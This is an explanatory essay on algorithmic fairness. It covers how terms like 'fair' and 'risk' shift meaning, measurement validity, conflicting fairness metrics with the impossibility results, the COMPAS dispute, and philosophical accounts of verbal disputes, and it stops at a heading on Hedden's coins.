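# How Fairness, Risk and Recommendation Are Read Differently in Algorithmic Systems, and the Unfairness That Results

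## How one word comes to carry several meanings in an automated system

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to score, sort and rank people. US courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. School districts rate teachers by formula, health programmes use predictions to pick patients for extra care, and welfare offices calculate benefits from wage records. Anyone who builds, buys, uses or regulates such a system, or feels its effects, is a stakeholder in it. The affected people are those it scores, labels or ranks, such as these defendants, teachers, patients and benefit claimants.

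Stakeholders in these systems often use the same words, especially "fair", "risk" and "recommendation", to mean different things. A statistician who calls a score fair may be referring to how its errors are distributed across groups, while a defendant may call the same score unfair because nobody gave them a chance to respond to it. Both can be right, but if nobody notices the difference in meaning, an agency may adopt a system based on an assurance that affected people understand differently.

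### From an idea to a person

Several steps separate a word from its result. Someone starts with an idea, for instance that some defendants are dangerous to release, and narrows it to a construct, a quality that people must infer because they cannot observe it directly. Developers then choose data and a formula to stand for the construct, a step called operationalisation. The formula produces a number, and a label often replaces it. A reader interprets the number or label and acts on it, and the action affects another person.

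The table shows these steps for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that is one of the main examples in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021). The last column lists possible shifts in meaning, not findings about this tool.

| Step | In a court risk score | How the meaning could shift |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Some defendants are dangerous to release | "Dangerous" may suggest violence, flight or any new offence |
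| Construct | Risk of recidivism (offending again) | Flight has dropped out |
| Operationalisation | A new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Number | A score from one to ten | A relative ranking can pass for a probability |
| Label | "High risk" | Everyone above a cutoff gets the same word |
| Reader | A judge | "High" may suggest violence, though a minor arrest counts too |
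| Action | Detention or release before trial | An estimate becomes a reason |
| Affected person | The defendant | The label may feel like a verdict on character |

Some labels suggest much more than others. Amsterdam's welfare-check algorithm, for example, marked some applications "investigation-worthy", a phrase that already suggests an action.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme from political science for the early steps. The scheme starts from a "background concept", the whole spread of meanings a word has, and narrows it to a "systematized concept", an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The measuring instrument and the measurements come only after that. This separates two questions that people tend to mix up: whether the definition is the one they want, and whether the instrument captures it. People with no technical training can debate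 the first question, but will find that hard once the definition exists only as code.

Machine-learning researchers often skip the explicit definition, according to Wallach and colleagues. Two of their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, widely used tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Both tests used a general definition of a stereotype and left paid online workers to fill in the rest. Workers could disagree about whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and the final score would combine their different answers under one name.

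A word's meaning can also shift late in the process, when people use the system. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews in which the sociologist Angèle Christin found that probation officers adjusted the inputs to a risk tool until it gave the score they thought a defendant deserved. The resulting score looked like the product of a formula but reflected the officer's own judgement.

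### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestedness

People loosely call a word like "fair" ambiguous or vague. These are different conditions, and they call for different remedies.

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, as "bat" does when it can refer to a flying animal or a piece of sports equipment. A word can also lack detail without being ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "aunt", which covers a mother's sister and a father's sister but has only one meaning. COMPAS's definition of recidivism is general in the same way. It covers both a shoplifting arrest and an assault arrest, so a judge who pictures only the assault has added a detail that the definition leaves open.

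A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague even when the speaker specifies the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of vagueness gives the example "tall for an eighteenth century French man", which still leaves some men on the border. Developers can remove borderline cases by setting a cutoff. If "high risk" starts at a score of eight, a defendant who scores seven is not high risk. But two defendants on either side of the cutoff may hardly differ, and a reader who sees only their labels cannot tell how close their scores were.

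The third kind of trouble comes from concepts whose proper use, the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". A clearer definition or a sharper line will not settle these disputes. Gallie imagined a sport, something like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team specialises in speed, another in direction. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and try to win over the rest, but they disagree about what counts as playing best.

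Gallie set out conditions for such a concept. It must be a term of praise, and what it praises must be open to revision as circumstances change and complex, so that people can rank the importance of its parts differently. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the term, and must have some grasp of their criteria. Because the two sides may still simply be confused and arguing about different things, Gallie added two requirements to rule this out. All sides must trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain the original achievement.

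Two siblings who earn ten pounds for raking a garden can disagree about a fair split without either misunderstanding the word. The older one cleared most of the leaves, and the younger one worked just as hard but cleared fewer. Paying by results is fair, and so is paying equally for equal effort. Gallie found a similar division in the idea of social justice, between giving individuals what they merit and securing a decent life for everyone who co-operates.

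Later researchers, including Mulligan and colleagues and Jacobs and Wallach, have applied the idea to fairness itself, and *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) still treats justice and fairness this way. The extension is reasonable, but it goes beyond Gallie's own examples, which were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion. It also fits some disputes about automated systems better than others, because the rivals in Gallie's account know about each other. A developer who doesn't know that claimants use "fair" in another sense is not yet in a contest with them. Explaining the difference may end that misunderstanding, whereas a real contest continues even after everyone understands each other.

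People can disagree this deeply and still be talking about the same thing. The usual explanation is that they share a concept but hold rival conceptions of it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated this in "The Jurisprudence of Richard Nixon", a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books, with a parent who tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind, but the instruction also covers other cases, and a child might later persuade the parent that one of the examples was wrong. The family shares a concept because its members agree on many standard cases of unfairness. They hold different conceptions if they have different theories of what makes those cases unfair, and those theories will lead to different judgments in harder cases.

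For Dworkin, someone who says "act fairly" appeals to the concept of fairness and leaves the listener to work out the best conception of it, while someone who lists exact rules lays down a conception. He thought it a mistake to call the first sort of instruction vague, since adding detail would turn it into a different sort of instruction. Much of the difficulty with automated systems follows from this distinction. A statute can simply tell officials to act fairly, but a programmer who wants to test a system for fairness with a formula has to pick a conception, whether or not anyone has authorised the choice.

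People may eventually agree on what fairness means. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Concepts and Conceptions* (2004) notes that John Rawls used the same distinction between a concept and its conceptions while defending one conception of justice as the best, which leaves room for such agreement. A contested concept is not necessarily an essentially contested one, whose meaning will always be disputed. This makes little difference to someone building a system this year, because people have not yet agreed.

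### Measuring what nobody can see

Once developers have picked a meaning, they still have to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach describe this work using measurement modelling, an approach from the social sciences. A measurement model is an explicit statement of how observable facts relate to an unobservable construct.

They begin with height, where the problem barely exists. If *h* is a person's true height, each reading from a ruler is *h* plus some error. If the errors are random and average zero, the average of many readings approaches *h*. If the errors tend in one direction, taking more readings does not correct them. For example, men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, and men overstate it more.

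Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, cannot be measured directly. The simplest approach is to use income in its place. If *s* is status, *i* is true income and *î* is recorded income, the developer assumes that *s* = *i* and that *î* = *i*, and so uses *î* as if it were *s*.

Each assumption can fail separately. Suppose an artist earns £12,000 a year and owns £2 million in property, while a bus driver earns £30,000 and owns nothing. The income measure ranks the driver higher. Better payroll data would not correct this, because the mistake is treating status as income. The second assumption failed in Universal Credit, a British benefits system, where income was the right thing to measure but was measured wrongly. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up the wages a claimant received within a rolling one-month window. A person paid £1,000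 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive less support as a result.

To find such failures before they hurt anyone, Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a measure's reliability (whether the same person gets a similar result on another occasion) and its construct validity (how well it captures the construct it is named after). They divide validity into seven aspects, three of which matter most for the meaning of words.

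Content validity is how well a measure matches the substance of the construct. Developers should be able to state which understanding of the construct they chose, include what belongs to it, leave out what does not, and combine the parts to reflect how they relate. Arrests are a poor measure of crime by this test because police make some false arrests and many crimes lead to no arrest.

Convergent validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with other trusted measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score from a model that rated teachers by changes in pupils' test results, although her principal, colleagues and parents of her pupils all gave her excellent reviews. A gap like that is a reason to investigate. Agreement can also mislead, since two risk tools that both count arrests will tend to agree even if neither measures crime.

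Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Teachers who know that their jobs depend on test scores teach to the test, and the scores then reflect something other than good teaching. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, describes an employer who uses past salary to measure employees' quality. Existing pay gaps between men and women, or between racial groups, then look like differences in quality. Jacobs sees a similar danger when a developer certifies a system as "fair" under a narrow definition, because the label can make unequal results harder to challenge.

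A study of American healthcare by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which Jacobs and Wallach use throughout their paper, shows clearly how a mismatch does harm. Health programmes wanted to offer extra care to the patients who would benefit most. Designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care to represent need. But cost also depends on access to care. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the model ranked them lower. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs were not in comparable health. The error came from substituting cost for need, so a model could make it even while forecasting cost accurately, and checking the forecasts would not reveal it.

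Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the research on algorithmic fairness result directly from mismatches of this kind. Their examples make a good case that the mechanism is real and recurs in very different fields, but they do not count how often it occurs, so the claim cannot be more precise than "many". The mismatch is also never the whole cause. Unequal access to care existed before the software did, and a better measure of need would have stopped the model from passing that inequality on but would not have removed it.

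One view treats fairness itself as a construct and formulas as ways of measuring it. On this view, people who argue over formulas, as COMPAS's vendor and critics did, are mostly arguing about values, though few defendants can read the formulas.

### What "algorithm" refers to

Even a word that sounds purely technical can have several meanings. Computer scientists use "algorithm" for a defined procedure. Donald Knuth's definition, which Mulligan and colleagues quote, requires that the procedure finish after a finite number of steps, that each step be exact, that it have inputs and related outputs, and that a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper. Under this definition, a procedure for sorting a list of names is an algorithm, but the judge who reads the list is not part of that algorithm.

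Scholars of communication and culture often use the word "algorithm" much more broadly. Christian Sandvig uses it to mean the overall process, including people's decisions about what the computer should do and how to present the result to the public. The anthropologist Nick Seaver treats algorithms as cultural objects, shaped by social life as much as by engineering. Some writers use both senses. Nicholas Diakopoulos defines an algorithm as a series of steps, but then writes of algorithms that make mistakes and operate with biases, which makes sense only if the word has its broader meaning.

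So two people who ask whether an algorithm is fair may be judging different things. An engineer who finds skewed arrest records in the training data may conclude that the algorithm is sound and the data are at fault. A critic who uses the broad sense counts the choice of data as part of the algorithm, and so concludes that the algorithm is at fault. The two meanings also lead to different remedies. Someone who wants a fairer procedure will adjust the scores or the cutoffs, while someone who looks at the whole pretrial process can ask whether the court needs the score at all. Part of the score's purpose is to get people to turn up for trial, and a text message reminding them of the date might do that.

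## Turning fairness into a formula, and why the formulas conflict

To find out whether a risk score is fair, researchers usually start by counting its mistakes. Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk, and two years later researchers look up which defendants police have arrested again. They can then sort the defendants into the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix. This one covers two invented groups of 100 defendants each.

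| | Group A, flagged | Group A, not flagged | Group B, flagged | Group B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 30 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Not arrested again | 20 | 30 | 12 | 58 |

Police rearrested 50 people in group A and 30 in group B, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. False positives are people the tool flagged but police did not rearrest, 20 in group A and 12 in group B. False negatives are people police rearrested but the tool had not flagged.

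Most measures of group fairness divide one of these counts by a larger total and compare the results across groups. The measures differ mainly in which total they use.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B | Question behind it | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged ÷ everyone | 50% | 30% | Does the tool flag both groups equally often? | A civil rights organisation |
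| False positive rate (FPR) | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not arrested again | 40% | 17% | If I stay out of trouble, what is my chance of a flag anyway? | A defendant |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 20% | 12% | How much of our community does the tool flag wrongly? | A neighbourhood group |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Correctly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 60% | 60% | How often is a flag right? | A judge |
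| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 40% | 40% | How often is a flag wrong? | A defence lawyer contesting a flag |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Correctly flagged ÷ everyone arrested again | 60% | 60% | How many of the people who will be a problem does the tool catch? | A police chief or a victim |

The same 12 people in group B make up 12% of the group, 17% of those whom police did not arrest again, and 40% of those flagged. A news report could call any of these the tool's "error rate". Which one stakeholders prefer often depends on what they know. A judge knows whether a defendant was flagged, but not whether they will be arrested again, and needs to know how far to trust the flag. Defendants who don't intend to offend want to know how likely they are to be flagged anyway.

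Statistical parity is the only measure here that ignores whether the predictions came true. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that it suits hiring and admissions, where an institution may want or be legally required to accept the same proportion of people from each group. It is much harder to justify for predictions of reoffending.

Calibration within groups applies to the score itself, before anyone turns it into a flag. A score is calibrated if each value corresponds to the same observed frequency in every group. If police later arrest 55% of the people who scored seven in group A, the score is calibrated only if they also arrest 55% of those who scored seven in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat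 people with the same score differently depending on their group. A calibrated score can still produce flags with unequal PPVs. If the cutoff is five and most flagged people in one group scored nine while most in the other scored six, a flag will be right more often in the first group.

There are many more measures. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues) counts at least six kinds of fairness in this field alone. Most group definitions share a general form, which *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives as |*m*(*G*) − *m*(·)| < ε, where *m*(*G*) is how the system performs on group *G*, *m*(·) is how it performs on everyone, and ε is a small tolerance. The system passes if its performance on every group is within ε of the overall figure. Users of the formula still have to choose *m*, the groups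 and the tolerance.

### Groups and individuals

A system can treat groups equally and still be arbitrary towards the people in them. Suppose a scholarship office receives 100 applications from each of two towns and has ten awards for each. It reads every file from Northtown and picks the ten best, but chooses ten Southtown applicants at random. Since 10% of applicants from each town succeed, the office satisfies statistical parity. Yet the best applicant in Southtown has a 90% chance of getting nothing, and two Southtown applicants with identical files can get opposite results.

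Equal error rates do not rule this out either. If a court flagged 30% of each group at random, then in both groups it would flag 30% of the people who were going to reoffend and 30% of those who were not. The two groups would have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, even though the flags would be useless for predicting who would reoffend.

Statistical parity can even reward deliberate mistakes, which Himmelreich and colleagues consider a serious defect in a fairness metric. If a court knew exactly who police would arrest, it would flag 50 people in group A and 30 in group B. To reach parity, it would have to flag 20 more people in group B who it knew would not be arrested, ignore 20 people in group A who it knew would be, or do some of each.

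Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative called individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In the mathematical version, someone first assigns a distance to every pair of people, which is small if the two are alike for the purpose at hand. The difference in how the system treats two people must not exceed the distance between them.

The definition compares people's chances, not just their results. Everyone in the Southtown draw has the same one-in-ten chance, so the draw itself would pass. The scheme as a whole fails, because an equally strong applicant from Northtown is certain to get an award.

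It is hard to decide who counts as similar, for example when two students have the same grades but one earned them while working nights. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best measure of similarity that society can agree on. Jacobs and Wallach object that this hides most of the problem, since similarity is an essentially contested concept. They object in the same way to a later framework for choosing among applicants, which assumes that each person's features accurately reveal their quality. In their view, the choice between group and individual fairness is a dispute about how much individual experiences should matter, which mathematics cannot settle.

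Another approach keeps group measures but applies them to smaller and smaller groups, such as women of one ethnic background and one nationality. Soon there is too little data on each group. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that a modest list of attributes relevant in Europe yields 2,592 combinations. In a group of one, a yes-or-no prediction is either 100% or 0% accurate, and neither figure means much. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed giving less weight to gaps in smaller groups, but this can remove protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, a system could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass.

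Himmelreich and colleagues sketch a different test, which requires a minimum level of performance for every group. An optimistic version treats the system as fair unless the data show a group below the minimum, while a pessimistic version treats it as unfair unless the data show that every group meets the minimum. With very little data, almost any system passes the optimistic version and almost none passes the pessimistic one, so someone still has to decide who bears the burden of proof.

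### Why the group measures conflict

In the invented court example, flags are equally reliable in both groups, and in each group the tool flags the same share of the people who are later arrested. The false positive rates still differ, and simple algebra shows why.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Of these, *pN* will have the outcome, and the tool catches a share TPR of them:

True positives = TPR × *pN*

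For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 60%, for instance, every six correct flags come with four wrong ones. So:

False positives = TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome. *N* cancels, which leaves:

**FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR**

This is an identity, true of any confusion matrix in which the tool flags at least one person correctly. With PPV and TPR both at 60%, the two groups come out as follows:

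- Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 40%
- Group B: (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 ≈ 17%

Among people who will stay out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The tool wrongly flags 20 of 50 such people in group A and 12 of 70 in group B. It makes more wrong flags in group A because it flags more people there, and those wrong flags are spread over fewer people who will stay out of trouble.

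Chouldechova uses this identity to show that when base rates differ, a tool with equal PPVs cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping its PPV at 60% would mean catching only about 26% of its future arrests. Raising group B's rate to 40% at the same PPV is impossible, because it would require catching 140% of the group's future arrests. The error rates can be equal if the PPVs differ. If both groups have a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, group B has 18 correct flags and 28 wrong ones, so a flag is right 60% of the time in group A and 39% of the time in group B. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be the best option in some cases, and notes that a court could produce them by using different cutoffs for different groups.

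Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result for scores rather than flags, using three conditions. The first is that the score is calibrated within groups, in the strict sense that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups. The third is that people with the outcome also have the same average score in both groups.

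The core of their proof is short. In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome: ten people with a score of 0.3 have a total of 3, and three of them have the outcome. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then, for a group with base rate *p*:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

For base rates of 50% and 30%, this gives two equations:

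- 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5
- 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3

If the base rates differ, the only solution to the two equations is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. This is perfect prediction, in which everyone without the outcome scores zero and everyone with it scores one. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the same score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help a judge identify who is riskier. All three conditions can be met only with perfect prediction or equal base rates, and nearly meeting them requires being close to one of these two cases.

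Chouldechova's version has a further exception, because it places no condition on how often unflagged people are later arrested. If every flag is correct, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the tool misses 40% of future arrests in each. The stricter conditions rule this out. In the invented groups, 20 of the 70 unflagged people in A would later be arrested (29%), compared with 12 of 82 in B (15%), so "not flagged" would mean a different level of risk in each group.

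These results hold however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges who wrote down probabilities would face the same conflict. The results do not show which measure to use, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. Which of these measures morality requires, if any, is a question for philosophers. Some fairness measures are compatible. Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed methods for equalising both error rates, which is possible because they do not also require calibration. Statistical parity adds further conflicts. When base rates differ between groups, it is incompatible with calibration, and also with giving the groups equal average scores both among people who have the outcome and among those who do not.

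### The COMPAS dispute

The most famous argument about these measures began in May 2016, when the US news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation into COMPAS and its use in Broward County, Florida. The article opens with two arrests. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, and a friend had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of eight and Prater a three. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

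Two cases cannot show bias, so ProPublica also obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to arrest records. COMPAS labels scores of one to four low, five to seven medium and eight to ten high, and ProPublica counted medium and high as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, from which readers can calculate all the measures.

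| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False positive share | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

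The article's table presented the first of these findings as "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", with 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for Black defendants. That wording could also describe a share of all Black defendants, which would be 21.8%, or of Black defendants labeled higher risk, which would be 37.0%. The comparison reverses on the last measure, because the higher-risk label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

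Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with a 37-page critique, arguing that the tool's flags were right about equally often for both races. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, says that ProPublica chose statistics that ignored the difference in base rates. Other researchers, led by Anthony Flores, tested COMPAS for calibration and found that it passed. Northpointe also accused ProPublica of presenting "model errors" as "target population errors", which it thought would lead readers to mistake a false positive rate for a false discovery rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied having mixed them up. ProPublica had calculated what it said it had, but Northpointe had a point that readers might misread the label.

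Northpointe's objection to the cutoff was weaker. Counting medium scores as higher risk raises the false positive rate for everyone, but ProPublica followed the company's own guide, which said that medium and high scores drew more interest from supervision agencies. The disparity grew when ProPublica counted only high scores. Black defendants with no new arrest were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk.

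Black defendants' longer criminal records account for only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior record and type of charge reduced the ratio to 1.72.

ProPublica also tried to get around the difference in base rates by comparing likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of rearrest. A flag multiplied the odds by 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. White defendants' odds rose by more but started lower, and in ProPublica's own counts, 59% of flagged white defendants were rearrested, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. ProPublica was therefore wrong to conclude from the ratios that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant.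 Comparing likelihood ratios also doesn't avoid the conflict between fairness formulas. A likelihood ratio is TPR divided by FPR, so by the same identity, equally reliable flags must have different likelihood ratios when base rates differ.

Both sides could therefore be right about the data. ProPublica compared the labels of people who had the same outcome, while Northpointe compared the outcomes of people who had the same label. Putting ProPublica's base rates, PPVs and TPRs into the identity gives its false positive rates exactly, because all these figures come from the same eight counts.

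However, the identity does not make a gap this large inevitable. If COMPAS had flagged 62.6% of the people who were later arrested in each group, which is its overall rate, and its PPVs had stayed the same, the false positive rates would have been about 39% and 28%, a gap of 11 points instead of 21. Any tool with similar PPVs will have some imbalance in its error rates, but its designers have some choice about where that imbalance falls.

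ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, a follow-up from later in 2016, reported that four groups of scholars had independently found the conflict. The headline holds only if base rates differ and a court insists on equally reliable flags. The article also describes how Chouldechova tried to reinterpret the scores so that error rates matched across races. The PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, a ten-point gap in reliability that some courts might accept. Other changes may have larger drawbacks. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which also used Broward County data, found that the trade-off between public safety and common fairness constraints can be large. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

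Some of the figures that both sides relied on were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, since each covers only people with one outcome. It changes the PPV more, because the PPV covers people with both outcomes. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the identity gives an overall PPV of about 52%, not 61%, so nearly half of all flags would have been wrong. ProPublica's main comparison changes little after the correction, but Northpointe's defence would need new figures for each race.

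Correcting the dataset would not have ended the argument. Hamilton (2019) analyses it as a conflict of discourse, starting with each side's choice of which classification error to count. Jacobs and Wallach see that choice as a value judgment, because equal positive predictive values (PPVs) give a score the same meaning for everyone, while equal error rates spread the burden of mistakes evenly.

### The score, the judge or the whole process

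ProPublica and Northpointe both evaluated the score. A score alone doesn't send anyone to jail, and the same error rates can cause very different amounts of harm depending on what a court does with the score.

Chouldechova works this out for a simple rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Suppose a flag meant 30 days in jail and no flag meant immediate release. At the Broward County rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, and white defendants who would not reoffend would spend 7. If the flag instead led to drug treatment or help finding work, a false positive might benefit the person flagged. Some tools have this purpose,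 including one that US federal courts use to plan supervision after conviction.

Real judges do not follow such a rule. One senior judge told Angèle Christin, whose interviews Mulligan and colleagues discuss, "I don't look at the numbers." In that judge's court, a score might change nothing, whether it was biased or fair. Scores mattered much more in a Wisconsin case described by ProPublica, in which Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a deal, with the prosecutor recommending a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said that it would probably have been 18 months originally without COMPAS. The fairness of the system therefore depends partly on how judges read risk labels, which an audit of the scores cannot measure.

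Evaluating a decision made with a risk tool also requires comparing it with the decision a judge would otherwise make. Legislatures adopted risk tools partly because they worried about judges' own biases. Brookings' *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist?* argues that if existing disparities come partly from biased witnesses, police and judges, replacing some human judgments with a formula could make the system fairer. A tool with unequal error rates might still improve on judges whose error rates are more unequal. The COMPAS figures alone cannot show whether COMPAS does, because ProPublica did not test what judges would have predicted for the same defendants.

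Mulligan and colleagues want the analysis to cover the whole pretrial process. They point out that courts need scores with a consistent meaning so that judges can interpret them, while arrestees want few false positives and equal false positive rates across groups. This wider analysis would also include the police, whose arrests supply the outcomes that every measure in this dispute relies on. Chouldechova raises this as a key limitation, citing FBI statistics in which police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

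Suppose that 60 people in each of the invented groups committed a new offence, and that police caught 50 of them in group A and 30 in group B. The true base rates would be equal, so the impossibility results would not rule out a score that was fair by every measure. But researchers would see base rates of 50% and 30% and conclude that a conflict was unavoidable. Someone who judged only the score would mistake a 20-point gap caused entirely by policing for a difference between the defendants.

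## What philosophers say fairness requires of an algorithm

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on many of the figures for COMPAS but disagreed about whether the tool was biased. They may only have been using the word "biased" differently, in which case clearer definitions would have ended the argument. Or they may have disagreed about what a court owes the people it judges, which clearer definitions would not have settled.

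### A dispute about a word or about a value

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, borrows an example from William James to tell these cases apart. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it. Once people separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because people disagree about what a word means.

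Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and its synonyms, then ask both sides what they still disagree about. If they find a disagreement, and settling it would settle at least part of the original dispute, then the dispute was not just verbal. Otherwise, it probably was. When people are arguing about what something really is, Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition a numbered name and using those names instead.

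Suppose "fair-1" means that flags are correct about equally often for each race, and "fair-2" means that people who stay out of trouble have the same chance of being flagged whatever their race. Both sides could agree that COMPAS was roughly fair-1 and was not fair-2. So far the dispute looks verbal, like the one about the squirrel. But without using the words "fair" or "biased", they could still disagree about whether a court should use a tool that wrongly flags Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Someone's answer to that question would largely settle what they thought of the tool.

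If the two sides also had to give up "should" and every other moral word, they could not state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks some concepts, plausibly including "ought", are so basic that people can still disagree when they have no other words to express the disagreement, so he does not conclude that moral disputes are verbal.

The result of the test also depends on who is arguing. Two auditors who both want a court to drop a tool may have a purely verbal dispute about whether to call it unfair or merely harmful. Mulligan and colleagues trace part of the COMPAS argument to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness, and that part was probably verbal too, but the rest was not. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) show that under certain conditions equal error rates are equivalent to an absence of envy between individuals, and equal positive predictive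 values (PPVs) to an absence of prejudice, and a person could care about one of these and not the other.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, offer an explanation for why neither side would give up the word if the real disagreement was about how courts should treat people. They describe two cooks who taste the same chili, which Oscar calls spicy and Callie says isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be right by their own standard of spiciness. But cooks tend to stop seasoning a dish once everyone calls it spicy, so Oscar and Callie are really working out whether to season the chili further. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers use a word in their own way to argue for how people should use it.

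The same thing happens when much more is at stake. In a debate about waterboarding, one speaker may follow the United Nations in counting severe suffering as torture if someone inflicts it to punish or to get information. Another may follow a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Each can say something true by their own definition, but neither wants to give up the word, because a practice is hard to defend once people accept that it is torture.

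"Biased" and "fair" have a similar effect on officials who buy software. ProPublica could have reported a difference in false positive rates without calling it bias, but the finding would have put much less pressure on courts. Northpointe had reason to dispute the word because it had customers to keep. Chalmers accepts that words can matter in this way in law and politics, so the two accounts are compatible. His test shows what the parties disagree about, and the idea of negotiation explains why they keep fighting over the word.

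Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over what a word should mean is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right for the word "fair". Negotiation isn't sufficient, because two marketing departments could negotiate over the word while thinking only of sales. Nor is it necessary, since two people who have never met can hold opposite views about how many innocent people a court may jail to prevent a crime. The COMPAS dispute was a negotiation over a word, and such a negotiation can't answer the moral question.

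### Hedden's coins

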